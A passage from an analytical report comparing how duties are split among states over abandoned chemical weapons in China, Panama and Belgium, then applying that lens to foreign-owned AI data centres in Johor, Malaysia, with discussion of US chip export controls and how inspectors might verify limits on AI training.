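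Japan had no right to dig in Heilongjiang, as the May ruling recognised. The September ruling relied instead on duties Japan could carry out without entering China, namely to search its own files, question former soldiers and pass on what it learned.

In 2007 the Tokyo High Court ruled against the victims in both cases. In March it upheld the first dismissal, reasoning that Japan could not have removed all the weapons because they were on Chinese soil, according to JURIST's *Japan court refuses to award damages in WWII-era chemical weapons leak case* (2007). On 18 July it overturned the September award, reasoning that Japan could not have prevented the injuries even if it had told China where the weapons were and how to dispose of them, according to The Japan Times' *Chinese hurt by abandoned arms lose redress on appeal* (2007).

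That is a strong claim, since the suit covered leaks and explosions between 1974 and 1995. Information from Japan might well have come too late for the earliest accident, two years after relations resumed, but it is harder to see why it could not have helped over the next two decades. According to China Daily's *Tokyo court throws out weapon case* (2007), the judges attached a rare two-page postscript calling for a political settlement, so they may have had doubts about ending the matter with their ruling.

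In theory, the Qiqihar victims had a stronger case, because their accident happened six years after the Convention took effect and four years after the memorandum, when Japan had already accepted a duty to destroy the weapons that hurt them. In early 2007, 48 plaintiffs sued for 1.43 billion yen, about 30 million yen each. The Tokyo District Court dismissed the claim on 24 May 2010. According to Shine's *Chinese victims of toxic gas lose damages case in Japan*, the court noted that residents had faced imminent danger from the weapons but held that the Japanese government was not responsible.

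The last of these rulings concerned another chance find, a mustard shell that injured two boys at Dunhua, in Jilin, in July 2004. Within weeks Japan confirmed that its army had left the shell and expressed regret and "sincere sympathy", according to Kyodo News' *Japan expresses regret over accident from chemical weapon in China* (2004). The Qiqihar payment had settled only that accident, and in January 2008 the boys sued for 33 million yen each. The Tokyo District Court dismissed their claim on 16 April 2012, as The Japan Times' *WWII-era poison gas suit rejected by court* (2012) reported. The judge said that Japan could not have identified the dangerous spot, and that the Chinese government had not recognised the urgency of dealing with shells in the area.

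Under the Convention, Japan must destroy the weapons whether or not it controls the land. In these lawsuits, however, its lack of control over the land was a defence, and in 2012 so was China's failure to act. This is legally consistent, because a promise to another state to destroy weapons does not automatically give injured people a right to sue. But the division of duties worked against the victims. China blames Japan for giving too little information about burial sites, a Japanese court pointed to China's lack of urgency, and no single court could weigh the conduct of both.

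Canada ALPHA says that none of the suits ultimately succeeded. Proof was a problem too. Li Guoqiang, a doctor, fell ill in 1987 after opening an unidentified canister for a gas company near Qiqihar. He told Yoshida that his lawyers could link his illness to the Japanese army only because a former soldier testified. Work-injury insurance had not covered him, and he was still 140,000 yuan in debt nearly thirty years later.

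### The injuries of May 2026

On 26 May 2026, a shell contaminated the arms of two Japanese workers in Jilin. They were recovering abandoned weapons, so their accident did fall within the memorandum's clause. They were treated by Chinese staff and in hospital, and flew home on 29 May, according to Central News Agency's *Two Japanese Injured Handling Abandoned Chemical Weapons in China* (2026). China's foreign ministry gave these details on 4 June in answer to a Japanese television reporter at a press conference.

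It was probably the first accident of its kind in the programme. In August 2025 officials had told an expert panel of Japan's Cabinet Office that they had received no reports, that year or earlier, of chemical contamination serious enough to need emergency transport. The injured were Japanese partly because Japanese staff lift the shells out of the ground, while China manages the site and drives the recovered shells to storage. At Mudanjiang, Chinese teams now clear away metal scraps first.

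This case was much easier than Qiqihar. Japan had sent the workers, so the clause obliged their own government to compensate them, and China's part was to provide medical help. But responsibility can be unclear even in planned work. At Jiamusi, where shells lie in a river, Chinese contractors under Chinese supervision build the barriers that hold back the water, and Japan takes on most of the responsibility for safety once they hand the structure over. The panel's chair worried that, with the tasks split so finely, something might happen that neither side was responsible for.

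### Soil and water

The Convention defines destruction as a process that makes chemicals permanently unsuitable for producing chemical weapons and munitions permanently unusable. The definition does not mention soil. If mustard agent survives in soil, China can argue that Japan must still destroy the agent by treating the soil. That argument fails once the agent has broken down, even though arsenic from some agents stays in the ground. The memorandum gives the highest priority to preventing pollution, but only during Japan's own operations. Neither text clearly assigns the cost of pollution that began decades before those operations.

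China says Japan must pay for the contaminated soil. In its 2023 position paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said the problem "remains unresolved". It asked the Convention's review conference to urge Japan to take responsibility for soil and water, and to have the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board study the problem. China's legal case is harder to make because the Convention's final text leaves out the duty China proposed in 1992 to undo the weapons' consequences. Japan could argue that the omission was deliberate.

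Japan has accepted a related burden by disposing of the waste from its plants, although the Convention does not require it to. By August 2025 there were about 1,700 tonnes of this waste, some of it containing arsenic. Japan had sent a trial shipment from Nanjing to an underground site in a German salt mine and was arranging another from Haerbaling. The panel discussed this waste at length, but not polluted soil. Japan may treat the two differently because it can weigh the waste from its own plants, while nobody knows how much soil eighty years of leaks have contaminated.

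The question may become pressing at Haerbaling sooner than older estimates suggest. Officials told the same panel that about 70,000 weapons remained to be destroyed there, some 56,000 of them still buried, and that they thought the work could be finished by the end of 2027. Their forecast rests on Japan's own revised estimate, which is far below the 330,000 buried shells given in a Global Times commentary. If Japan is right, the pits could soon be empty before the two governments have agreed what to do about the soil.

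At home, Japan has dealt with such problems without waiting for a treaty to assign them. In 2002 road builders at Samukawa, near Tokyo, broke old beer bottles containing mustard and tear gas on the site of a former naval arsenal, and six workers developed rashes and other symptoms. Japan declared the agents to the OPCW as old chemical weapons and kept the polluted soil in tents under 24-hour guard while it planned how to treat it. At Kamisu, north-east of Tokyo, residents fell ill in 2003 after drinking well water with 450 times the permitted level of arsenic, apparently from an agent the Japanese army had made. Investigators had found no shells or agent there, so Japan had nothing to declare under the Convention, but the government still helped to pay the residents' medical costs.

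## Panama and Belgium: foreign weapons under other divisions of duty

Japan accepts that it must destroy the weapons its army left in China, but states do not always have or accept such a duty for their weapons in other countries. In 2017 the United States destroyed its own wartime gas bombs on San José Island in Panama without accepting that the Convention obliged it to. In Belgium the army collects and destroys gas shells from the First World War, many of them German, and Germany has no treaty duty to help. These two cases help show which results come from the rule on abandoned weapons and which depend on Japan and China.

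### Eight weapons on San José Island

The United States had a chemical weapons programme in Panama from at least 1930 until 1968, according to the Central American magazine Envío. At first it was meant to defend the canal, and from 1943 the Americans also tested how chemical munitions performed in the tropics. Some of the tests took place between 1943 and 1947 on San José, a Pacific island about 55 miles from Panama City. Newsroom Panama's *US chemical weapons in Panama destroyed* (2017) links the munitions to a lease signed in 1942.

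A state that lets a foreign army test bombs on an island has not necessarily agreed to keep the unexploded ones, though the lease might have raised the question of whether Panama had.

*2nd Chemical Battalion team destroys WWII munitions* (Holl, 2018), an article by a US Army public affairs writer, reports that Panama asked about the danger as early as 1978. Panama joined the Convention in 1998, around the time developers became interested in the island. In 2001 a private company surveyed the island and recorded chemical weapons, some of them American. The next year OPCW inspectors identified eight there. Panama declared the weapons as abandoned, probably before the inspection, since such inspections check what a state has declared.

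Panama's *Concept Plan for the Destruction of Eight Old Chemical Weapons* (2017) lists six 1,000-pound bombs believed to hold phosgene, a gas that damages the lungs, and one 500-pound bomb believed to hold cyanogen chloride, which stops the body using oxygen. The eighth item was an empty, rusted-through cylinder that both Panama and the OPCW considered already destroyed. The seven bombs were few compared with the hundreds of thousands of shells in China, yet they stayed where they were for another fifteen years.

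### A dispute over liability

The US Army accepts that the weapons were American. The two governments disagreed about what duties followed from that, but apparently not about who made them.

In the early 2000s the United States offered to train Panamanians to clear the island in exchange for a release from liability, according to The Bulletin's *Panama still waits for U.S. to dispose of toxic bombs*. Panama wanted the Pentagon to remove the weapons itself. In August 2004 Panama publicly refused an American plan, probably the same offer. Foreign Minister Harmodio Arias said the United States had demanded exemption from responsibility for leaks from any war supplies on the island, which would have made Panama responsible for any damage there, according to The Tico Times' *Panama Refuses U.S. Plan To Clean Pacific Island* (2004).

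The American demand makes more sense given what else US forces had left behind. Since 1999 Panama had also been asking the United States to clean up three firing ranges beside the canal. Ramón Morales, a former Panamanian ambassador to the United Nations, called San José "a mini problem compared to the rest of the country". He told Common Dreams (2013) that, unofficially, some 20 people had died after handling American munitions of all kinds. The Convention covers only chemical munitions, but if Washington had accepted a legal duty on San José, Panama could have pressed it harder about the rest.

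The dispute then continued for years with little progress. Douglas's *Bush's last stop* reports that President Martín Torrijos complained to President George W. Bush, during Bush's visit to Panama, that American efforts to remove the munitions were insufficient. In April 2013 the OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, told the Convention's review conference that destruction of the eight weapons "has not even started". He said Panama had reported them as abandoned, "as verified by the Secretariat", according to the news agency Pressenza. His wording does not make clear whether the inspectors had confirmed that the weapons were abandoned or only that they existed. Panama's ambassador blamed "certain States that are part of this Convention" without naming the United States.

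A month later Panama asked the United States to help assess the weapons, not to remove them. In November 2013 Foreign Minister Fernando Núñez Fábrega announced that the United States had agreed to remove the bombs and bury them in the New Mexico desert. The Pentagon replied that moving them to the United States was not an option and that the two countries were not discussing it, according to Nextgov's *Chemical Arms in Panama Won't Be Sent to U.S. for Disposal* (2013). American specialists examined the site in June 2014 and completed their assessment in January 2016.

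### Abandoned weapons become old ones

In 2016 the US Defense Department asked Congress for authority to destroy the weapons. The U.S. House of Representatives (2016) listed the provision in April. In July, *Authority to destroy old chemical weapons in Panama* (Siegel, 2016), a message by the director of an American environmental group, included the text of a draft. The draft allowed spending of up to $30 million and described the work as "ex gratia", meaning done as a favour, without admitting a legal duty.

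Under the draft's conditions, Panama had to change its declaration to list the weapons as "old" rather than "abandoned". It also had to state in writing that it understood the United States was not legally obliged to destroy any other munitions the tests had left on the island, and did not intend to do so.

Under the Convention, the change of label should not have made a difference. The annex requires abandoned weapons that are also old to be destroyed under the rules for abandoned weapons. Calling a bomb "old" does not settle whether a foreign army left it there without consent. In practice, the procedure depends heavily on what the host state declares. The host starts the consultations on destruction, and if it stops describing the weapons as abandoned, no other state has an obvious reason to insist that they are. Siegel warned that the clause might set a precedent for the United States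 to avoid its treaty obligations elsewhere.

The draft shows only what the Defense Department wanted, but Panama's later conduct fits the draft's first condition. By June 2017 Panama was describing the weapons to the Executive Council as old and calling their destruction its own obligation. Holl also writes that the Convention made Panama responsible for destroying them.

According to Newsroom Panama's *US chemical weapons in Panama for removal*, the two governments based their agreement on Article IV, paragraph 12. In that paragraph, all members make a general promise to help others that ask for information or assistance in destroying chemical weapons. It has no rule on abandoned weapons and does not oblige anyone to pay. The United States nonetheless agreed to finance and carry out the operation, which is roughly what the annex would have required of an abandoning state.

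This deal was better for Panama than the one it refused in 2004, because Americans would do the dangerous work themselves. But if the final terms followed the draft, Panama gave up its best legal argument about any bombs found later. China made no such concession, and its 1999 memorandum with Japan covers weapons found later.

### Twelve days in the rain

Panama planned to destroy the bombs where they lay, because most still had fuzes and their age made them unsafe to move. The Technical Secretariat agreed that there was no workable way to transport them, and that no previously approved technology suited bombs in that condition and location. Crews would use shaped charges, which direct a blast at one point, to break the bombs open during heavy rain. The rain would react with the phosgene and cyanogen chloride in the bombs and dilute the resulting acids. Panama's modelling predicted that the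 gas would stay within the work area.

The method would not work for most of the weapons in China, because mustard agent lasts much longer in the ground than either gas and several of the other agents contain arsenic, which no reaction can destroy. Chemistry therefore partly explains why Japan has been slow and the United States was fast in 2017.

In September about 150 specialists, including American soldiers and Panamanian police, took part in destroying the weapons. Viet Nam News' *US destroys old chemical weapons left in Panama* reports that a former Panamanian official who visited told AFP he saw six helicopters and a large supply ship. The crews destroyed the weapons in four groups over about twelve days. They needed rain for each explosion and dry weather afterwards to check that the hazard had gone. The fragments went to the United States for disposal, although the Pentagon had refused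 to take the bombs.

Delvalle (2017), in *Statement by H.E Ambassador Willys Delvalle*, told the Executive Council on behalf of Panama that OPCW inspectors were on the island from 13 to 25 September and that the last weapon's destruction was verified on 4 October. Some of the checking may therefore have relied on recordings or documents, and Panama's plan allowed remote monitoring. The OPCW's *Modifications to the Arrangement with the Republic of Panama Governing Inspections* (2017) lists only the OPCW and Panama as parties to the inspection arrangement, whereas Japan is a party to the arrangement for the mobile plants in China. The United States therefore had no formal role in the inspections, even though its own soldiers were doing the work being inspected.

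Delvalle thanked the United States for its "cooperation". That is the annex's word for what the host owes, so he reversed the usual roles.

### Belgium's yearly harvest of shells

Germany first used poison gas on a large scale near Ypres, in Belgium, in 1915. Farmers and builders in the surrounding region, the Westhoek, still dig up about 200 tons of unexploded First World War munitions a year, and about 5 percent of them are chemical, according to the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation*. That suggests about ten tons of chemical munitions a year. The Belgian army's bomb disposal service, DOVO, collects and destroys them, and Belgium reports the finds and their destruction to the OPCW.

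The 1925 cut-off excludes these shells from the rules on abandoned weapons, so nobody has to decide whether a shell that was fired and failed to explode was "abandoned", or work out which army fired it.

The Convention requires fairly little for shells this old. Belgium must declare each new find within 180 days, and the Technical Secretariat inspects to confirm that the weapons are as old as Belgium says. Belgium then treats them as toxic waste under its own law and tells the Secretariat what it is doing to dispose of them. The annex sets no deadline for finishing. One would be hard to set because nobody knows how many shells are still in the fields, though Japan and China have set five deadlines despite the same difficulty.

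The work was seriously interrupted in August 2012, when a gas bomb exploded inside the destruction plant at DOVO's base in Poelkapelle and put it out of action, according to *DOVO explosive ordnance disposal facility*, a page by Willemen Groep, which built the replacement. The Belgian ministry's spokeswoman said the site had enough safe storage until 2016 and blamed the regional governments for not providing money for repairs, according to The Trench's *From Flanders' entrenched politics*. Belgium's regions control environmental policy, so even a country acting alone had to settle which of its governments should pay. Construction of the new plant finished only in September 2016.

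The OPCW's Director-General visited Poelkapelle in April 2019 and received an overview of its work, according to Diplomat Magazine's *OPCW Director General Visits Belgium* (2019). Belgium's defence ministry has commissioned a second destruction plant there, according to Willemen Groep's *Installation de destruction de munitions DOVO*. Belgium appears to be preparing for work with no foreseeable end, which it is funding with its own public money.

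Italy also destroys old weapons on its own soil, and it too has needed changes to its timetable. According to OPCW's *Report of the Sixty-Eighth Session of the Executive Council* (2012), the Council set terms for destroying the weapons in March 2007, and in February 2012, two days after adopting Japan's new plan, it decided on Italy's request to modify those terms. Unlike Japan, Italy could apply for the change by itself. It was still briefing the Council on the work in March 2017 (OPCW, 2017).

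### The three cases compared

| | Japan and China | Panama | Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was identified as responsible? | Japan, after joint surveys | The United States made the weapons, but Panama took formal responsibility for destroying them | Belgium, whichever army fired the shell |
| Who paid? | Japan, apart from some inspections that the OPCW funds | The United States, as a voluntary act | Belgium |
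| Who did the work? | Japan runs the plants; China guards and transports the shells and helps to dig | The US Army, with Panamanian police | The Belgian army |
| How long did it take? | Destruction began in 2010 and continues | Fifteen years from the OPCW's inspection, with about twelve days of destruction | No end date |
| What happened when the home state disputed its role? | Japan had dropped its objection by 1997 | Panama relabelled the weapons, and the United States destroyed only those eight | No home state had a duty to dispute |

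The Convention's cutoff date matters most for who pays. China and Belgium both have large numbers of shells that a foreign army left in their soil, and the main legal difference between the two cases is when the shells were left. If the cutoff had been 1914, Belgium might have had a claim on Germany, provided that shells fired in battle counted as abandoned. Because the cutoff is 1925, Belgium bears the cost.

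Panama complicates this, because the United States paid without accepting the rule. It may have paid simply to keep good relations with Panama or to avoid embarrassment at the OPCW. But Washington cared enough about the word "abandoned" to make its removal a condition in the draft. So although nobody formally applied the rule, it probably helped Panama by giving it something to trade that Belgium lacks, a legal claim that the United States wanted to end.

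Japan and the United States responded differently to the same treaty text, so the difference must come largely from the parties. The joint surveys in China were enough to overcome Japan's early objections. The American origin of the weapons on San José was never seriously in doubt, so better evidence could not have ended that dispute. China was also a much larger neighbour with a long list of grievances about the war, and had fought for the rule in Geneva. Morales described how hard it was for "a little country like Panama" to get results. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of Panama's size from that of Washington's worry about its other munitions.

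Accepting the role of abandoning state also brought Japan regular supervision by the Executive Council and an obligation without a known limit. The United States took on a fixed obligation, costing at most $30 million. No similar supervision followed the work on San José, and under the draft terms the United States would have nothing to report if another bomb appeared. The $30 million ceiling works out at about $4.3 million for each of the seven bombs, far above the average of about €47,000 that Japan had spent per weapon by 2023. This comparison favors Japan, because a task force with ships and helicopters costs much the same for seven bombs as for seventy.

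Dividing duties between Panama and the United States probably delayed the work on San José by several years. Lake Kussharo is a useful comparison because it also involved few munitions, but Japan alone controlled the lake. Japan began destroying its 26 munitions about four years after raising them, while Panama and the United States took fifteen years to start on eight weapons that inspectors had already located. The argument over liability accounts for much of that time. Part of the difference, though, is probably because Japan could move its munitions to a plant near the lake, while the bombs on San José were too dangerous to move.

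Belgium and Italy show that a state holding all the duties can also be slow. Belgium pays for disposal and its own farmers plough up the shells, so it has a strong reason to act, yet it took about four years to replace a broken plant. That weakens the idea that work at Haerbaling would have gone quickly if one government had both paid for it and controlled the land. It also suggests that China's criticism of Japan has some value, since no foreign government presses Belgium to repair its equipment, and for its oldest shells the treaty gives the OPCW no deadline to enforce.

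In a recent variation, Germany has declared some weapons as abandoned, and inspectors have checked them. *Arrangement Between the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2024) sets the rules for inspecting the plant at Munster. Its only parties are the OPCW and the German government. OPCW (2025) reports that the Council's delegation to Munster in March 2025 found modern equipment for dealing with weapons from the Second World War. Germany can manage without a foreign partner, but a poorer host with the same declaration might not be able to.

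No home state in these cases both rejected the duty and refused to pay. Japan objected at first and then accepted, and the United States denied a duty but paid. The Executive Council can hear a dispute over who left the weapons, but it cannot make an unwilling government send its engineers. If the United States had refused outright, Panama would still have had to destroy the bombs on its island.

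## Johor: data centres owned by one country and hosted by another

A chemical shell abandoned in Jilin involves two countries, Japan and China, while a rack of AI chips in Johor, the Malaysian state across the water from Singapore, can involve five. Malaysia hosts the rack, firms from two other countries may own the building and the chips, and a tenant in a fourth country may rent the computing power. The United States also claims a say because American companies design most of the advanced chips.

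### Who owns what

Johor's data centre industry grew because Singapore ran short of land, water and energy. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and set strict limits when it lifted the pause in 2022, so developers turned to Johor, according to Computer Weekly's *Alibaba Cloud opens Johor cloud region*. Industry estimates from mid-2026 put the capacity planned or under way in Johor at about 5.7 gigawatts, more than three times Singapore's projected total.

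National totals for Malaysia's data centres differ widely because they measure different things. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) quotes the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, as saying on 4 November 2026 that the country had 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23.5 gigawatts. But 117 is the number of approved projects, and only 55 were operating that month, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). Industry estimates in The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* put capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about half of it serving the Chinese market. That capacity is about 6 percent of the minister's figure, so most of the approved capacity is probably not yet running. Of the 27 projects that a government task force had approved by July 2026, 16 are in Johor, according to *27 Data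 Centre Projects Worth RM225.97 Billion Approved In Malaysia* (2026).

Many of Johor's data centre operators are foreign. Johor is the largest Asia-Pacific market for the Singapore company DayOne, according to The Business Times' *DayOne sets up Johor training hub, expands KL shared services centre*. Hsiao's *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion* (2026) reports that by October 2026 banks had committed 30 billion ringgit (about $7.3 billion) to DayOne's expansion there, and that the company was charging customers for more than one gigawatt of capacity. That capacity may include sites outside Johor. Khaleej Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) also names ZDATA from China, NTT from Japan and Bridge Data Centres, which is backed by the American investment firm Bain Capital. The Chinese company Alibaba Cloud opened two data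 centres in Johor in 2026.

Data centres often use an arrangement called colocation, in which the operator provides space, power and cooling and another firm brings the computers. Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of a Singapore cloud company called Megaspeed, imports its own servers and chips and installs them in rented data centres, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate, Tan writes. If so, the building was Malaysian, the chips belonged to a Singaporean group and a Chinese company used them. Malaysian officials call Speedmatrix a tenant because it rents space, but this report calls it an owner because it owns the chips, and calls Alibaba the tenant.

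A larger arrangement, in Malaysia but not necessarily in Johor, involves ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that ByteDance would use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, in 500 systems worth some $2.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. The United States bars the sale of these chips to China. Aolani Cloud would own and operate them, and it says its customers have no claim on the hardware, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. Aolani's investors include a Singapore venture capital firm, and its holding company is in the Cayman Islands. A treaty that put duties on the owner's home state would have to specify whether that meant Singapore or the Cayman Islands. The question will matter more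 as Aolani grows. It plans to expand from about 80 megawatts in Malaysia to as much as 580 by 2027, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026).

A small number of countries host most of the advanced chips in public clouds, which rent computing to anyone, according to a global census cited in *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026). The census sorts countries into a "Compute North" that can develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mostly only run it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. The study notes that location can overstate a country's control, because control also depends on ownership and supply chains. A census of public clouds could also miss a cluster reserved for one tenant, as Aolani's would be for ByteDance. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked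 among the top ten importers of AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China, according to *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a commentary by trade lawyers in The National Law Review.

### What an inspector would need

Suppose governments had agreed to limit large training runs, and an inspector wanted to check a site like the YTL one. The host controls the building, power supply, permits and entry. The owner has the hardware inventory, remote controls and usage logs, possibly in another country. The tenant has the code, data and trained model.

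| Task | From the host | From the owner | From the tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Entry, customs records, and power readings as a rough check | Inventory with serial numbers | Nothing |
| Detecting a large training run | Entry, and power readings over several weeks | Usage logs and records of traffic between the chips | Code or job records that show what the run was for |
| Checking a model's safety tests | Little beyond entry | Logs that tie the model to the machines that trained it | The model, the test data and the results |

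Counting chips depends least on the tenant, but an inspector has to enter the data centre to do it. Power use gives only a rough idea of how many chips a site has, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. Chips rarely draw exactly their rated power, and the processors, storage and cooling around them draw power too. The American rules on remote access, described below, apply once a data centre provides Chinese companies with the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. At 700 watts each, those chips would use about half a megawatt, which would be hard to notice in a large site's electricity bill.

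A chip count is also weak evidence that the chips will still be there a week later. Johari has acknowledged that some companies rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips legally and then smuggled them abroad. An inspector would therefore need serial numbers and repeat visits, and would need to be clear about what each visit proved. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that American officials, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected it and found no illicit transfers, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*. Eleven months later the ministry replied that its visits were routine monitoring and that it had never cleared the company.

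Detecting a training run requires the owner's records, because the steady load of a long run can look similar on a power meter to that of a popular chatbot. The owner's logs could show which machines exchanged data constantly, as they do in training, and who was using them. They might not show what the work was, since a tenant that rents whole machines can run its own software on them. A tenant could also divide a run between sites in different countries, and Malaysia could supply records only for its own part.

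The building matters much less for safety tests. A tenant could train a model in Johor, copy it out and test it in Beijing. The inspector would need access to the model, to repeat the tests or watch them, and proof that it was the one trained in Johor. That proof would have to combine the owner's logs with the tenant's records. Malaysia could help very little unless the tenant had staff or an office there.

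*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) defines control of AI infrastructure as the ability to observe a system, make and validate decisions about it, and act on them. Malaysia can act by refusing a permit or cutting the power, but it observes very little. In November 2026 Johari said his ministry did not yet have details of operators' customers in China, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). An analyst told the newspaper that operators had never had to provide such details and that most had promised their clients confidentiality. Colocation operators may not know who the final users are either. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to supply some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services. It may therefore know more than the Malaysian government about who uses its chips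 in Johor.

### What Malaysian law reaches

Malaysian officials regulate the data centre buildings closely but have asked far fewer questions about what the computers inside them do. New projects in Johor must show where their electricity will come from, and in late 2025 the state banned two categories of data centre that use extreme amounts of water. The concern about electricity is understandable, since the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects data centres to take about 40 percent of Johor's supply by 2035, according to *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands* (Hsiao, 2026).

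In June 2025, after reports that a Chinese company was training language models on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, the trade ministry said that neither the chips nor servers containing them were controlled goods under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, according to Malay Mail's *Miti reviewing trade compliance* (2025). The next month, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export, re-export or tranship high-performance American AI chips. Importing them still does not require a permit.

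This left the authorities poorly placed to respond when suspicions about Megaspeed became a public scandal in November 2026. On 10 November Johari said no credible evidence or foreign request justified investigating Speedmatrix. Two days later he said he could not see what law would apply if the firm had bought chips for its own use in the data centres, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). On 13 November his ministry said it was checking with customs whether any of the chips had left the country. After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related firms, the ministry arranged for all data centre operators to be told not to host or serve them.

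Malaysia maintains that it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. The instruction of 24 November came very close to enforcing them, though officials presented it as advice. Malaysia has strong reasons to comply. Data centres and cloud computing brought in 123.5 billion ringgit of approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, about 35 percent of the country's total, and the United States was the largest foreign investor overall. But a host government knows local facts that a foreign one may get wrong. The American blacklist placed three of the seven firms in Malaysia, but the ministry pointed out that one of them, PT Megaspeed International, was Indonesian and had no data centre business in Malaysia.

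The government plans a law that would make operators disclose their sites, electricity use, number of imported chips and largest customers. The Digital Ministry expects to present a bill to Parliament in 2027. Johari has said that the disclosure will cover only chips subject to American export controls. A register limited to those chips could leave out machines that an AI agreement would need to count, because a limit on training would apply regardless of who made the chips.

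Johari also said in November that the United States, as the producer, should vet buyers and tell Malaysia which companies intend to bring chips in, so that Malaysian authorities can monitor them, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. China makes a similar request when it asks Japan for burial records. In both cases, another government has some of the information about what is at the host's site.

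### American rules that follow the chips

American export controls apply to advanced chips even after the chips reach another country, but for several years it was unclear whether the controls stopped Chinese firms from renting them. A rule of October 2023 barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not expressly mention rented computing. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, warned that supplying chips to cloud firms that train models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible military-intelligence or weapons use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

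Congress and the executive both moved to close the gap in 2026. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The same month, a notice in the Federal Register set conditions for some chip sales to China, including a requirement that buyers screen remote users. On 16 November BIS released an interim rule on remote access, which took effect three days later (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

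The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the sender knows that the centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the American measure of a chip's power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates this to about 750 H100 chips. ByteDance's planned 36,000 chips are 48 times that number, and each is more powerful than an H100.

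Several provisions address ways a tenant might evade the limit. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the limit applies to linked data centres as a group, including sites that share workloads over a network. It also covers a customer outside China that trains models for someone in China. Data centres are expected to check who owns their customers, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign that the seller must resolve before it ships anything. If the use of installed chips later changes, the firm responsible must seek permission. Data centres that already served Chinese companies on a large scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

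A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports every month, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The reports must give the parties, destination, product, product performance, quantity and date. They would give Washington much of the shipment data that an inspector would want for a count in Johor, but would not show whether the chips were still there.

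The rule restricts who uses the chips, but not what most users do with them. Under it, an American company could train a system of any size in Johor, and nobody would have to show that the system had passed a safety test. The main penalty is commercial. A data centre that ignores the 90-day deadline faces future export restrictions, and Washington can blacklist companies or restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. This is a powerful threat to an operator that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips, but it would matter less to a tenant that had already finished training its model.

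BIS also says that the new rule only spells out what the 2023 wording had always prohibited. *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, written by trade lawyers, doubts this, with some reason. In March 2026 Nvidia defended the ByteDance plan by saying that the export rules allowed such clouds "by design", and Tom's Hardware reported that BIS supported the plan. Companies that built in Malaysia on that understanding now have to ask whether their earlier contracts were legal. A former manager of a data centre project there told Mustaffa that up to half the future capacity signed for in South-east Asia might never be built, though he spoke anonymously and offered no data.

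### Inspection and the proposals for it

No treaty or US–China agreement yet provides for inspecting data centres, but researchers have worked out how such checks might operate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The researchers caution that much of the technology still has to be built or tested against determined cheating.

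In Johor, each approach would need help from a different party. Features inside the chip depend on the manufacturer, which is usually American. Attaching a device to a machine requires the owner's agreement and Malaysia's permission to enter. A technician who reported a hidden training run would need legal protection in Malaysia, or in the country from which the owner runs the machines.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of AI training and verify the caps by tracking chips and checking their use. The monthly American reports could be a starting point for tracking new shipments. For chips already abroad, the United States and China would still need the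 host country to grant access.

For now, each government investigates under its own law. Malaysia says it will check Speedmatrix independently while working with Singapore and the United States. CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* reports that Singapore is examining whether servers that passed through its territory on the way to Malaysia then went elsewhere, contrary to what the companies had declared. Singaporean authorities said on 12 November that they had received "limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts in Singapore's 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other firms.

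## Applying the weapons rules to a foreign-owned data centre

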